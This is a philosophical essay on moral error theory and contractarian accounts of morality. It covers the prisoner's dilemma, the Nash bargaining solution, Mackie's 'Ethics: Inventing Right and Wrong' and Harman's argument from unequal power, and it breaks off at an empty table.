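# Morality as an invented bargain: contractarian foundations for value after error theory

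## Error theory and the bargaining problem

Moral error theory is the view that moral judgments presuppose an objective authority that nothing has. If it is right, "stealing is wrong" is no truer than "Zeus is angry". People who accept the theory still have to live together, and some philosophers and economists reply that morality was always a human device for doing so. They treat it as a set of rules whose content we can explain, and perhaps justify, as an agreement that leaves each party better off. Thomas Hobbes gave an early version in the seventeenth century. Since the 1970s, the philosophers J. L. Mackie, Gilbert Harman and David Gauthier and the economist Ken Binmore have built versions that differ considerably from his and from one another. They disagree mostly over whether people have reason to keep such an agreement, whether power should shape its terms, and what anyone owes to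 those who have nothing to offer.

### What error theory removes and what it leaves

In *After Metaethics*, McPherson and Plunkett (2025) set out the standard form of error theory. On this view, someone who thinks that torture is wrong has a real belief, and when she voices it she purports to describe torture, but there is no wrongness for the belief or the sentence to describe. Atheists similarly hold that religious believers mean what they say but that what they say is false. Error theory therefore differs from noncognitivism, the view that moral talk expresses feelings or issues commands and so does not aim at truth.

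The usual argument for error theory has two steps, and a critic can dispute either one. The error theorist first identifies a commitment that we can't give up and still be talking about morality, often to demands that bind you whatever you want, and then argues that nothing in the world satisfies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* (2007) illustrates these steps with phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. A phlogiston theorist who hears about oxygen might claim that he was right all along, since oxygen is what he meant. Nobody should accept this, because phlogiston was supposed to sit in flammable material and escape during burning, while oxygen comes from the air. Someone who gives up the idea that phlogiston escapes is no longer talking about phlogiston.

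Error theory is narrower than it sounds. It denies that anything is morally permissible, just as it denies that anything is morally wrong, so it does not imply that torture is permissible. An error theorist can hate cruelty and fight it as hard as anyone. Most error theorists also keep the ordinary "ought" of prudence, as in "you ought to see a dentist", which is relative to what you want or what is good for you. The contractarian reply depends entirely on this prudential "ought". A few philosophers extend the error to every kind of reason, and on their view a bargain is no help, because nobody would have reason to strike one.

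If error theory is true, people still have to decide what to do with their moral talk and rules. Lutz (2014), in *The ‘Now What’ Problem for Error Theory*, imagines Errol, who has just finished a dissertation defending the theory when his friend Rachel, watching the news about a serial killer, asks him if it isn't awful. Lutz points out that Errol cannot choose his reply by asking what he morally ought to say. He can only ask what would serve his goals, such as believing truths, keeping his friends and living in a world with few murders.

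Each of Errol's obvious options has a drawback. He could keep his moral beliefs in daily life and his error theory in philosophical discussion, but then he would believe and disbelieve the same thing. He could stop using moral talk, but that would strain the friendship and remove a useful check on his bad reasoning about his own interests. Or he could treat morality as a story and play along. But Lutz thinks that someone who refrains from stealing merely because it is wrong in the story is no longer playing along, just like a Sherlock Holmes enthusiast who runs to Baker Street to warn Holmes about Moriarty. Lutz proposes keeping the moral words and attaching them to something real that is close enough to what they used to mean. In the example he develops, they refer to the speaker's own attitudes, so when Errol says "murder is wrong", he reports that he disapproves of murder.

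The terms of a mutually beneficial agreement could also fill this role, and in one respect they are better suited to it. Errol's disapproval of a rule is a fact about Errol, so if he and Rachel differ over the rule, each may be reporting their own attitude accurately, and they have nothing further to investigate together. They can, however, both investigate whether the rule leaves both of them better off than having no rule.

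The philosopher Crispin Wright objected to Mackie's charge of error, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Error theory and fictionalism* records. If the point of moral talk is to secure the benefits of cooperation, then some moral claims serve that point and others don't, so why not call the ones that serve it true and drop the charge? An error theorist can answer that ordinary speakers mean moral claims to bind people regardless of their purposes, which takes more than serving a purpose. This dispute is about the old meaning of moral words, and the proposed bargain looks the same whichever side is right.

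### Agreement without moral facts

Contractarianism is the view that moral rules are those self-interested parties would agree to for mutual advantage, meaning that each party does better under the agreement than without it. The idea goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon challenges Socrates to refute the view, which Glaucon takes to be common, that mainly self-interested people created morality by agreement (Moehler, *Contractarianism*).

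Contractarianism is attractive after error theory because it assumes so little. It needs people who have preferences and can choose means to their ends, and some idea of how they would fare without rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, these people are motivated to accept constraints because others can hurt them and because others can help them. None of this refers to right or wrong. But these assumptions may not yield anything recognizable as morality. Messina and Wiens (2020), in *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, describe it as well known that such theories have difficulty finding principles that are both uniquely rational and morally compelling.

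Contractualism is a different view from contractarianism, despite the similar name. It holds that moral rules are those people could justify to one another as equals. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if any principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* distinguishes the two views by people's aims. A contractarian bargainer wants the most she can get for herself, while a contractualist pursues her interests only in ways she can justify to others who have interests of their own. Both offer justifications, but the bargainer does so because justifications get others to do useful things, and she would lose interest in them if they stopped working.

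The difference matters to an error theorist because contractualism starts from the equal moral status of persons, which is the sort of fact that error theory denies. Someone could still adopt equality as a personal commitment and build on that, but this would give people who don't share the commitment no reason to accept the result.

Some psychologists use "contractualism" for both contractualist and contractarian views. Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational contractualism*, call a theory contractualist when it identifies ideal moral judgments with what rational bargainers would agree to. Such a theory is contractarian in the terms used here. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, object that conflating the two hides the role of fairness standards in how people reason about a bargain.

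### Why self-interested people would want rules

The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about two arrested robbers that gave the dilemma its name. In a version from the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players, here called Ann and Ben, each lay one card face down, marked "cooperate" or "defect", and a banker awards them points. They play once. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

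| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So she does better by defecting whatever he does, and he can reason the same way about her. If both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

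Mutual defection is an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing only their own. If Ann alone switches to cooperating, her payoff falls from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because Ann can raise her payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting alone. But moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Moving from mutual defection to the outcome where Ann gets 5 is not a Pareto improvement, because Ben's payoff falls from 1 to 0.

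An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no Pareto improvement on it remains. Mutual cooperation is Pareto-optimal, but so are the two outcomes in which one player exploits the other, because helping the player who got 0 means taking something from the player who got 5. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't single out the cooperative outcome. Ann and Ben could also toss a coin to decide who exploits whom, but that would give each an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 each gets from mutual cooperation.

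Gauthier and others have taken this game to reveal something about the nature of morality. A rule against defecting would leave both players better off by their own standards, and they can see that without first settling whether defecting is wrong. One weakness of this idea is that agreeing to the rule does not change the payoffs, so a player who expects the other to keep the agreement still gains 2 points by breaking it.

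### The bargaining problem

Only one agreement in the card game looks worth making, so the players have no terms to dispute. In real cooperation, there are usually many arrangements that would be better than none, and people rank them differently. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) made this problem precise by asking how much each of two people should expect to get when they can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way.

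He idealized heavily, assuming that both people are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed about each other's preferences. In the simple case he treated, neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so neither can wreck the other's crops to get a better deal. These conditions are rather different from those in which people have actually settled their moral rules.

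Nash represented each person's preferences with utilities, which are numbers based on their choices among gambles. If Ann is indifferent between getting a bicycle for certain and having an even chance of getting a car or nothing, the bicycle's utility is halfway between the utilities of the car and nothing. The zero and unit of each person's scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the method provides no way to compare the size of Ann's units with Ben's.

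A bargaining problem then consists of all the pairs of utilities the two could reach by agreeing, together with the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if no agreement is reached. Call the utilities from an agreement v₁ and v₂, and those at the disagreement point d₁ and d₂. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point:

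(v₁ − d₁) × (v₂ − d₂)

Why a product? Nash did not assume it. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proved that only this one meets them. Ozdaglar (2005), in *Lecture 15*, gives them as four axioms:

1. Pareto efficiency. No available agreement is better for one party and at least as good for the other. If there were one, they would have cause to reopen the talks.
2. Symmetry. If the two parties' positions are interchangeable, they get the same.
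3. Invariance to scale. Changing the zero or the unit of someone's utility changes nothing real, so it should not change the agreement.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the parties would settle on some agreement, and other agreements that they would not have chosen become unavailable, they still settle on it.

The proof first uses the third axiom to rescale both utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). No available pair of utilities can then add up to more than 2, because mixing a small chance of such a pair with (1, 1) would produce an agreement whose product exceeds the maximum of 1. All the available pairs therefore fit inside a square that is symmetric between the two parties and has (1, 1) on its edge. If everything in that square were available, efficiency and symmetry would select (1, 1). By the fourth axiom,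 (1, 1) remains the solution when the unavailable pairs are removed.

Philosophers dispute the axioms, and Gauthier prefers a different bargaining rule. The symmetry axiom needs careful examination if morality is to do without moral premises. Nash defended it as expressing equal bargaining skill, so on his interpretation it describes the parties rather than requiring fairness. Some contractarians go further and assume that the parties start from symmetrical positions. John Thrasher objects that this is a substantive constraint to which contractarians are not entitled, while Johanna Thoma defends such assumptions.

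### The largest product and the largest sum

Utilitarians would choose the arrangement with the largest total benefit, which can differ from the one people would reach by bargaining. Levine and colleagues illustrate the difference with a case in which two people must divide ten tokens. Each token is worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second, and if they fail to agree, neither gets anything.

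| Tokens to first / second | Value to first | Value to second | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 10 | $0 | $20 | $20 | 0 |
| 4 / 6 | $4 | $12 | $16 | 48 |
| 5 / 5 | $5 | $10 | $15 | 50 |
| 6 / 4 | $6 | $8 | $14 | 48 |

The sum of their gains is largest when the second person takes everything, but then the first person gains nothing and has no reason to agree. The product of their gains is largest when each takes five tokens. The total is then $5 lower, but both people gain.

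If the second person's tokens were worth $200 each, the Nash split would still be five and five. The extra value multiplies every entry in the last column by the same number, so the same row still has the highest entry, as the third axiom requires. Levine and colleagues write that the Nash solution gives more to a person who needs more to achieve the same gain, such as a large person who needs more food. They do not mention that in their own token case, the first person needs two tokens to gain what the second gains from one, yet gets no extra tokens, because a constant difference in how much each unit benefits people does not affect the split. Their claim does hold when appetites run out at different points. If three meals fill the small person and seven fill the large one, the solution for ten meals is three and seven.

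### Ann and Ben divide ten units

Now suppose Ann and Ben are dividing ten units of a good, and each values every additional unit as much as the last. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. The product of their gains is largest, at 25, when each gets five units.

The solution changes if Ann gets 4 when they fail to agree and Ben still gets 0. At 5 and 5, Ann's gain is now only 1, so the product of their gains is 1 × 5 = 5. The product is 2 × 4 = 8 at 6 and 4, 3 × 3 = 9 at 7 and 3, and 4 × 2 = 8 at 8 and 2. The solution is therefore 7 for Ann and 3 for Ben. When units have a steady value, a quicker method is to give each party what they would have had anyway and split the rest equally. Ann's 4 leaves 6 to share, so she gets 4 + 3 and Ben gets 0 + 3.

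Ann has contributed nothing new, but she has gained bargaining power, the ability to get better terms because one loses less if talks fail. If talks failed at an even split, she would lose one unit and Ben would lose five, so only she can hold out for more. At 7 and 3, they would each lose three. The arithmetic is the same whether her 4 comes from her own savings, from luck, or from something she took from Ben last year. John Rawls described the principle that results when nothing constrains the starting point as "to each according to his threat advantage", and he did not think it was a principle of justice.

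How much Ann gains from her fallback of 4 depends on what kind of fallback it is. Nash derived his solution a second time, in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), from a model of the negotiation itself, and later economists have studied models in which the parties take turns making offers and lose something by delay. In one that Ozdaglar works through, every refusal carries a small risk that talks end for good and leave the parties with their fallbacks. As that risk shrinks towards zero, the result approaches 7 and 3. In another, the fallback is an outside option, which Ann may leave the talks to take. Two equally patient bargainers would then settle close to 5 and 5 despite her 4, because she has no reason to leave for 4 when she can have 5 by staying. An outside option worth 6 would raise her share only to about 6, whereas a disagreement point of 6 would raise it to 8.

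## Mackie: morality is made, and can be remade

Nash's bargainers already want an agreement and only have to settle its terms. J. L. Mackie, an Australian philosopher who taught at Oxford, asked why we would want rules of conduct at all if there are no objective moral requirements. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he answered that morality is a device that serves a purpose. That purpose stays much the same, but the rules that serve it well can change with human circumstances.

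### The case against objective values

The book opens with the sentence "There are no objective values." Mackie meant that no requirements hold regardless of what anyone wants, chooses or agrees to. Like most error theorists, he kept the "ought" of prudence. Kalf (2018) explains in *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory* that this "ought" stops applying if the person loses the desire behind it.

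Moral convictions vary from society to society, and Mackie argued that people's different ways of life explain this better than the idea that everyone perceives the same values but some people perceive them badly. His better-known argument is that objective values would be too "queer" to exist. They would be unlike anything the sciences describe, and, as Moberger (2017) notes in *Not Just Errors*, becoming acquainted with one would have to be enough to make a person comply. Mackie compared an objective demand for payment to an invisible hook fishing for the money.

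The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 1978, mostly sided with Mackie but thought this argument too quick. Electrons are queer too, since they get from one point to another without passing through the points in between, and we believe in them because they explain what physicists observe. Hart thought the real trouble with objective values is that they explain nothing we can't explain better without them. Mackie's rival explanation of why people believe in them was that we tend "to read our feelings into their objects" (quoted in *Patterns of objectification*). Someone sickened by cruelty, for example, mistakes the feeling for a perception of something in the cruel act itself.

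### The problem that morality solves

For his positive account, Mackie drew on four earlier writers who broadly agree on why people need morality. In Plato's *Protagoras*, the sophist Protagoras tells a story in which early humans have fire and crafts but cannot live together. They gather in cities for safety from wild animals, but they wrong one another and scatter again, until Zeus sends them justice and a sense of shame and orders that everyone get a share. Hobbes argued that people who compete for the same goods and fear one another will fight even when all of them would prefer peace, so they need a sovereign to enforce restraint.

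Hume added that the problem arises only when people care mostly about themselves and those close to them and there is also not enough of what they want. If goods were as plentiful as air, or if we loved strangers as we love ourselves, rules of property would have no use. G. J. Warnock, Mackie's contemporary at Oxford, argued in *The Object of Morality* (1971) that human affairs tend to go badly for several reasons, including scarce resources and poor information, and that morality helps mainly by countering our limited sympathy. Mackie agreed, in a passage that Kalf quotes: "The function of morality is primarily to counteract this limitation of men's sympathies".

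Mackie kept Hobbes's thought that restraint needs backing, but he did not think that outside force could supply all of it. He added what Hart describes as an inner counterpart of the sovereign, a sense of obligation that supports the same restraints. Mackie illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which two soldiers hold neighbouring posts. If both stay, they will probably hold off the enemy until help arrives. If both run, the enemy breaks through and each is less likely to survive. But each soldier has the best chance if he runs while the other stays, so two soldiers who think only of their own survival will both run. They would be safer if someone chained them both to their posts, and a sense of honour that makes each feel bound to stay has the same effect.

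### Why it pays to be able to promise

Promising shows how the device works between people who act at different times. Hume imagined two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Suppose Ann's is ripe today and Ben's will be ripe tomorrow, and a day's help leaves the recipient 3 better off and the helper 1 worse off. If each helps the other, both end up 2 better off. But once Ben has helped, Ann can keep all 3 by staying at home tomorrow. Ben foresees this and doesn't help, so neither gains anything.

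Now suppose Ann and Ben live among people who make promises. Ann promises to help tomorrow. If she breaks her word, her neighbours will blame her and stop trusting her, and if she was brought up as they were, she will feel guilty. As long as all this outweighs the 1 she saves by staying at home, she will turn up. Ben knows this, so he helps today. Each of them is 2 better off than they would be if nobody could promise anything. Ann benefits even though she is the one constrained, because nobody would have helped her if she had been free to back out.

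On this account, promises need not bind by their nature. Mackie calls promising an institution, meaning a social practice whose participants follow a pattern of behaviour and press one another to follow it. Chess is also an institution in this sense. An outsider can report that people in a village must keep promises, just as one can report that rooks may not move diagonally. A villager who says "but you promised" also backs the practice and joins in its demands. Brandon, in *The Anthropocentricity of Ethical Norms as an Argument for Subjectivism*, points to Mackie's suggestion that the truest teachers of moral philosophy may be Locke's outlaws and thieves, who keep faith with one another because their gangs would otherwise fall apart.

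Promises are useful only if people can rely on them. Lossau (2022), in *Mackie and the Meaning of Moral Terms*, reports an example in which the rulers of country A promise those of B that they will fight C if C attacks B. Mackie found it hard to settle whether A should keep its word on a single occasion, and turned to the general practice of giving such assurances. If countries often give shaky assurances, C's rulers will tend to believe that A will stay out, while B's rulers will believe that it will fight. Giving shaky assurances is therefore likely to be worse than either giving none or giving only ones that countries will honour.

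The farmers' arithmetic shows that each of them gains from having the practice, but not that each gains from every promise they keep. Hume's "sensible knave" supports honesty in general and cheats when he thinks he can get away with it. Mackie replies partly that knaves overrate their chances, because most people without a conscience hide it badly and others shun them. He also held that the practice works only if people acquire a disposition to keep faith without working out the payoff each time. As Hart puts it, nobody can switch such a disposition on and off to suit a calculation. The disposition therefore extends further than self-interest alone would, which is how Mackie makes room for kindness to animals and to severely disabled people.

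This reply works best for people who already have a conscience. Mackie says that the prudent course for them will almost always be the moral one, since they will have to live with themselves afterwards. He has less to offer a skilled knave who feels no guilt, and he admits that some people will sometimes lose by acting morally. Ridge (2020), in *Reinventing Ethics*, traces this to Mackie's view of reasons. For Mackie, the most basic kind of rationality is doing what satisfies your present desires, and even concern for your own future is rational only because you happen to have it. Critics can fairly ask whether rules that rest on such reasons bind anyone, but Mackie did not claim that the rules had any further authority.

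### Morality in the narrow sense

The argument from limited sympathies supports only the part of morality that Mackie calls morality in the narrow sense. This is a system of constraints on conduct, such as rules against violence, theft and deceit. Its main purpose is to protect other people's interests, and the agent experiences the constraints as checks on his natural inclinations. Morality in the broad sense is whatever principles a person ultimately lets guide his choices, including his ideas about what makes a life good.

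Narrow morality has to be social. Ben can't rely on a rule that Ann has thought up and told nobody about, and Mackie calls such private rules worthless for this purpose. Broad morality can vary from person to person. Ben may think the best life is one of prayer and Ann may think it is one of good company, but they can still trade days of harvesting. Mackie also warns against assuming that the narrow rules must win when they conflict with everything else a person cares about.

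Mackie's quarrel with utilitarianism follows from the same idea of what morality is for. Utilitarians ask each person to promote everyone's happiness, which Mackie called an "ethic of fantasy" because people are not motivated that way and will not come to be. He looked for rules that fit fairly permanent human motives. He also objected that utilitarians would let one person's happiness replace another's whenever this raised the total. The bargainer has a similar complaint about the division of tokens that produced the largest sum but left one person with nothing.

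### What to keep and what to change

Mackie wrote that "morality is not to be discovered but to be made". He anticipated the reply that people made it long ago, and he agreed, but said it may need to be "in part remade". The word "invented" can mislead. Brandon compares morality with language, since nobody sat down and invented English or found it in the nature of things. People's needs sustain a language and limit its form, and the same holds for moral rules.

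For example, Mackie thought that the duty to keep promises was worth preserving but that patriotism, as a virtue, might have "outlived its usefulness". His account of what morality is for suggests why they might differ. People still need to rely on promises, now from strangers as well as neighbours. Patriotism extends sympathy only as far as the border, which may once have been a large gain, but it can worsen conflict between countries that have a great deal to lose by fighting. Someone who disagrees with Mackie about patriotism would have to argue about its effects, because insisting that loyalty to one's country simply is a virtue would not settle the question.

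This method is better at explaining why people want some system of rules than at choosing one. Ann and Ben need a rule because their sympathies are limited, but more than one rule would benefit them both. They could exchange a day for a day or, if Ben's help is worth enough to Ann, she could repay each day with two. Hart worried instead that Mackie made morality sound too easy to reshape, because Mackie said too little about guilt, indignation and remorse, and seemed to assume that someone thinking calmly could always find a sensible trade-off. People who feel guilty about disloyalty will not stop feeling guilty because a philosopher has shown them that loyalty is no longer useful.

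### Birds that groom one another

A year after the book, Mackie (1978), in *The Law of the Jungle*, took up an example from Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Dangerous ticks infest a species of bird. A bird can remove them from most of its body but not from the top of its own head, so it needs another bird's help. Dawkins compares three inherited patterns of behaviour:

- Suckers groom any bird that needs it.
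- Cheats accept grooming and never give it.
- Grudgers groom strangers and birds that have groomed them, but never again groom a bird that has cheated them.

If there are only Suckers and Cheats, the Cheats do better because they receive the same care and spend no time giving it. The Suckers die out, even if the ticks then kill every remaining bird. Grudgers change the outcome only if there are enough of them. Among Cheats, a Grudger wastes its effort helping one stranger after another that never helps it back. Above a critical proportion, Grudgers help one another often enough to prosper, while the Cheats exploit the Suckers until none are left and then dwindle. So a population of Cheats and a population of Grudgers are both evolutionarily stable, meaning that once either type is common, neither of the other two can take over.

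Dawkins had argued that natural selection does not work for the good of groups. Mackie found an exception in Dawkins's own example. Suppose the birds live in isolated regions, with the three types in different proportions in each. Some regions will end up with only Cheats and others with only Grudgers. The ticks then wipe out the Cheat populations, and Grudgers can move into the empty territory. Every surviving bird is a Grudger partly because groups of Cheats die. Dawkins read an earlier version of the paper and agreed, but stressed that the groups must be isolated.

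The example shows that a practice of returning help for help can spread even though nobody designed it and no participant understands its purpose. Mackie thought that natural selection might have produced morality itself, but that this would need a careful account, and he denied that anyone can argue directly from what animals do to what people ought to do. He still expected such games to be instructive for moral philosophy, and Binmore, who acknowledges a debt to him, later developed the idea at length.

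Mackie also compared Suckers to saints who repay evil with good, whereas Grudgers act on the maxim "Be done by as you did". Saints therefore make life easier for cheats, and enough saints could endanger everyone who reciprocates. Mackie thought the danger small in practice because two thousand years of preaching have produced very few saints.

The paper also describes a limit on how far anyone can deliberately remake morality. Dawkins ended his book by saying that humans alone can rebel against their genes. Mackie replied that humanity cannot act as a single agent with foresight. He cited the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a few modest conditions and always give coherent results. This fits the advice in *Ethics* that someone whom the existing morality does not suit should try to modify it "at least locally" rather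 than destroy it.

### Defending moral rules after denying moral facts

Many readers have thought the two halves of Mackie's book contradict each other. Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, quotes Gilbert Harman's joke that it is as if Mackie had proved that God does not exist and then asked whether He is wise and loving.

Much of the difficulty goes away when we look at the questions Mackie asks in the later chapters. He asks whether some of the rules *we want people to adopt* should forbid certain acts whatever the consequences, not whether any acts are in fact forbidden in that way. An error theorist can answer this question because it concerns what people want and what rules would get it for them. But Mackie also goes on using moral words, and philosophers disagree about what he thought he was doing with them.

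Jonas Olson reads Mackie as a conservationist, someone who would have us take the first of Errol's options and set error theory aside outside the seminar room. To support such a reading, Caroline West cites Mackie's statement that views about the status of morality and views within morality are "completely independent". This is weaker evidence than it looks, since, as Kalf points out, Mackie was distinguishing his own scepticism from the attitude of a rebel who rejects conventional morals. In a posthumous paper, which Ridge cites, Mackie explained that by moral views he had meant only approving of some things and condemning others. And in 1980 he wrote that we are more likely to get morality's benefits without its drawbacks if we "see through" its claim to objective authority, whereas a conservationist would want us to stop seeing through it once we left the seminar.

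Throughout the later chapters of his book, Mackie writes of adopting and accepting moral principles, never of pretending to. Richard Joyce nevertheless reads him as wanting us to carry on with morality as a fiction, relying on the last page, where the phrase "useful fiction" appears. But what Mackie calls a fiction there is the *objectification* of moral values, and he says it is disputable whether exposing it would be dangerous. Ridge and Kalf add that the word "fiction" occurs nowhere else in the book. This is not quite right, since Berker finds Mackie complaining of utilitarianism's "characteristic fictions", but that complaint does not support Joyce's reading.

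Moberger, Ridge and Kalf all think that Mackie wanted to reform moral concepts, and there is direct evidence that he did. In a footnote to a 1976 book, he wrote that ethics needed a "conceptual reform" and that he hoped to discuss it in another book. The three differ over what the reform involves. Kalf thinks that Mackie wanted to give moral words new meanings, much as we could decide to use "witch" from now on to mean a marginalized woman in black clothes. Moberger and Ridge think that moral words already have a harmless sense, in which they concern what our institutions require, and that we only need to drop the other sense. Ridge calls this pruning and compares it to what we can do with the word "luck". We can stop believing that some people have a lucky streak that will help them at the next table, and still say that a player who drew four aces was lucky.

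Kalf objects that pruning would leave the content of morality as it was, although Mackie wanted to change it. Ridge answers this well by pointing out that Parliament can change what is legally permissible in Scotland without changing the concept of law. Similarly, if moral claims concern institutions, we can make "patriotism is a virtue" false by ceasing to encourage patriotism. Ridge also shows that where Kalf takes Mackie to be replacing our concept of the good, Mackie is discussing the utilitarians' concept. But if institutions make moral claims true, pruning has the awkward consequence that a cruel institution can make cruel claims true. A critic inside that society then has to argue for changing the institution, and cannot say that its defenders have misreported what it requires.

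Berker goes further and denies that Mackie was an error theorist in today's sense. By his count, Mackie says 46 times that there are no objective values and 14 times that there are no objective moral values, but never that there are no moral values. Berker takes Mackie's statement that "these claims are all false" to refer to the claim to objectivity that people attach to their moral judgments, not to the judgments themselves. He thinks the judgments can still be true, just as "that shovel is red" can be true even if most people are mistaken about what colours are. Late in his life, Mackie described his position as an adequate reply to nihilism about value. Berker concedes that his reading does not explain why Mackie also called himself a moral sceptic.

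Lossau examines the passage that is hardest for both Berker and the pruners. In it, Mackie says he does not think it "going too far" to say that the claim to objectivity belongs to the "basic, conventional meanings of moral terms". In an earlier book, he had used "basic meaning" for the conditions under which a sentence is true. If he meant the same thing here, ordinary moral sentences are untrue after all, and it is hard to see how anyone could prune the claim away. Lossau takes the cautious phrasing as a sign that Mackie was sympathetic to this stronger view, which he had held in 1946, but deliberately left the matter open because his case against objective values did not depend on it. The 1976 note makes it hard to believe that he had no reform in mind, but he may well have left undecided whether the old moral words already had a sense that suited it or would have to acquire one.

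## Harman: why not harming outweighs helping

Mackie explained why people with limited sympathies would want some rules of conduct, but not which rules people of unequal strength would agree on. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), Gilbert Harman argued that this inequality explains why most of us think it is worse to harm people than to fail to help them. He saw this view as a compromise between the strong, who would gain little from a duty to help, and the weak, who would gain a great deal.

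### Morality as a running agreement

Harman holds that a group has a morality when its members implicitly agree about how to treat one another. They agree in the sense that each intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to follow them too. The agreement lasts as long as they have these intentions, and nobody has to sign anything or remember when they agreed. They may find it hard to say what they have agreed to, just as members of an orchestra or a team of acrobats can often tell that someone has broken their understanding without being able to write it down.

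Harman (1983), in *Justice and Moral Bargaining*, describes these conventions as the result of "continual tacit bargaining and adjustment". He borrows Hume's example of two people rowing a boat. Each prefers a different pace, but they keep adjusting to each other until they row at the same rate, usually somewhere between the two. The boat was Hume's main illustration of a convention, according to Pomona College's *Political Philosophy* (2018), and Hume thought similar incentives sustain property rights.

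Harman adds that the parties to a moral convention differ in power and resources. Suppose Ann and Ben are rowing a boat together, and Ann likes to row at 30 strokes a minute and Ben at 20. If both badly need to get across, they may settle near 25. If Ann hardly cares whether they get across, she can hold out for a faster pace, and if she later comes to need the crossing as much as Ben does, the pace may drift back toward 25. Harman thinks the weight we give to helping people, compared with not harming them, shifts in the same way.

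Harman's account also explains why people comply. To agree, in his sense, is to intend to do your part if others do theirs, and someone who intends to do something is already motivated to do it. Someone like Hume's knave, however, only pretends to agree so that he can take advantage of those who do. Harman says that such a person may or may not have a reason to join in sincerely.

### How relativism differs from error theory

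Harman's relativism covers only what he calls inner judgments, such as "you ought not to do that" or "it was wrong of her to leave", and not judgments such as "he is evil" or "that institution is unjust". An inner judgment implies that the person has a reason to act differently, and Harman thinks this reason must come from intentions the person shares with the speaker. He imagines a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up caring only about his fellow gangsters and is on his way to kill a bank manager, Bernard J. Ortcutt. We can call him a criminal and send the police after him, but according to Harman, we misuse language if we say he ought not to kill Ortcutt, because nothing we care about gives him a reason to stop.

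Loren Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism* (1979), answers that the gangster would understand us. If we told him that he ought to get on with killing Ortcutt, he would agree and might even feel encouraged. If that sentence makes sense, its denial should too. There is usually no point in telling the gangster that he ought not to do it, but there could be a point in telling someone else, such as a friend who hates murder but also thinks that people should honour their contracts. Lomasky seems right, but Harman's explanation of where moral rules come from doesn't depend on the claim about language that Lomasky rejects, so it can survive the objection.

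Harman and the error theorist both reject the idea that an act can be wrong for someone apart from any agreement or intention. The error theorist concludes that "stealing is wrong" is untrue, whereas Harman thinks it can be true relative to an agreement, just as a dog can be large for a chihuahua without being large for a dog. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) distinguishes the relativist, who thinks conflicting moral judgments can both be right, from the sceptic, who thinks no moral judgment is ever right.

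Harman allows that many people may use moral words in a way that presupposes that the same rules apply to everyone. Someone who finds out that this is false could give up the words, but Harman would rather revise them, as Einstein revised "mass" and "simultaneous" after rejecting an assumption behind their earlier use. His comparison differs from that of error theorists, who liken wrongness to phlogiston. We still count a Newtonian physicist's statement about an object's mass as right if it is right relative to the physicist's own frame of reference. Harman would likewise count an unrevised moral judgment as right if it is right relative to the speaker's own morality.

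Harman later drew a similar comparison with grammar. Someone who thinks everyone should follow the grammar of his own dialect is mistaken about other people, but most of what he says about grammar is true of his dialect. *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?* quotes this comparison and objects that Harman has not explained why this is the best way to decide which claims count as true. Kagan observes in *Answering Moral Skepticism* that relativism will look like a denial of morality to anyone who thinks morality must include truths that hold everywhere and always. The dispute may therefore be about how much of its old meaning a word must keep. Harman and an error theorist could disagree about that and still give the same account of how people came to have rules against stealing.

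### The argument from unequal power

In 1967, the philosopher Philippa Foot drew attention to the difference between our duty to aid people and our duty not to interfere with them. In *The Indispensability Argument for the Doing/Allowing Asymmetry*, Fischer states the common belief that, other things equal, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm. Harman uses the case of a doctor who could save five dying patients by cutting up a sixth and giving them his healthy organs. Most people think the doctor must not do this, although they also think he should help as many patients as he can. Harman finds this especially puzzling if our moral feelings come from sympathy, since there are five people to sympathize with on one side and one on the other.

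Harman's explanation starts with people who differ in wealth and strength, and who each want an agreement that serves their own interests. If they all refrain from harming each other, everyone benefits, rich or poor, strong or weak, so they can all accept a strict rule against harm.

A rule that everyone must do as much as possible for people in need would give nearly all its benefits to the poor and the weak. The rich and the strong would resist it, because they would provide most of the help and receive little in return. The likely compromise is a strict ban on harm and a weaker duty to help, which is roughly what most people believe in. Harman says that he is explaining this feature of our morality, not endorsing it.

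This explanation works only if morality is an agreement about what to do. Two people who disagree about how much each should do for the other may well compromise, but if they disagree about the height of a mountain, they have no reason to settle on a figure halfway between their estimates.

### A model of the compromise

The numbers below are invented to illustrate Harman's argument, and his paper contains none. A strong party and a weak party choose among three rules. The last two columns give the Nash products for two disagreement points, the first where both parties get 0 and the second where the strong party gets 3 and the weak party gets 0.

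| Rule | Strong | Weak | Product, fallbacks 0 and 0 | Product, fallbacks 3 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
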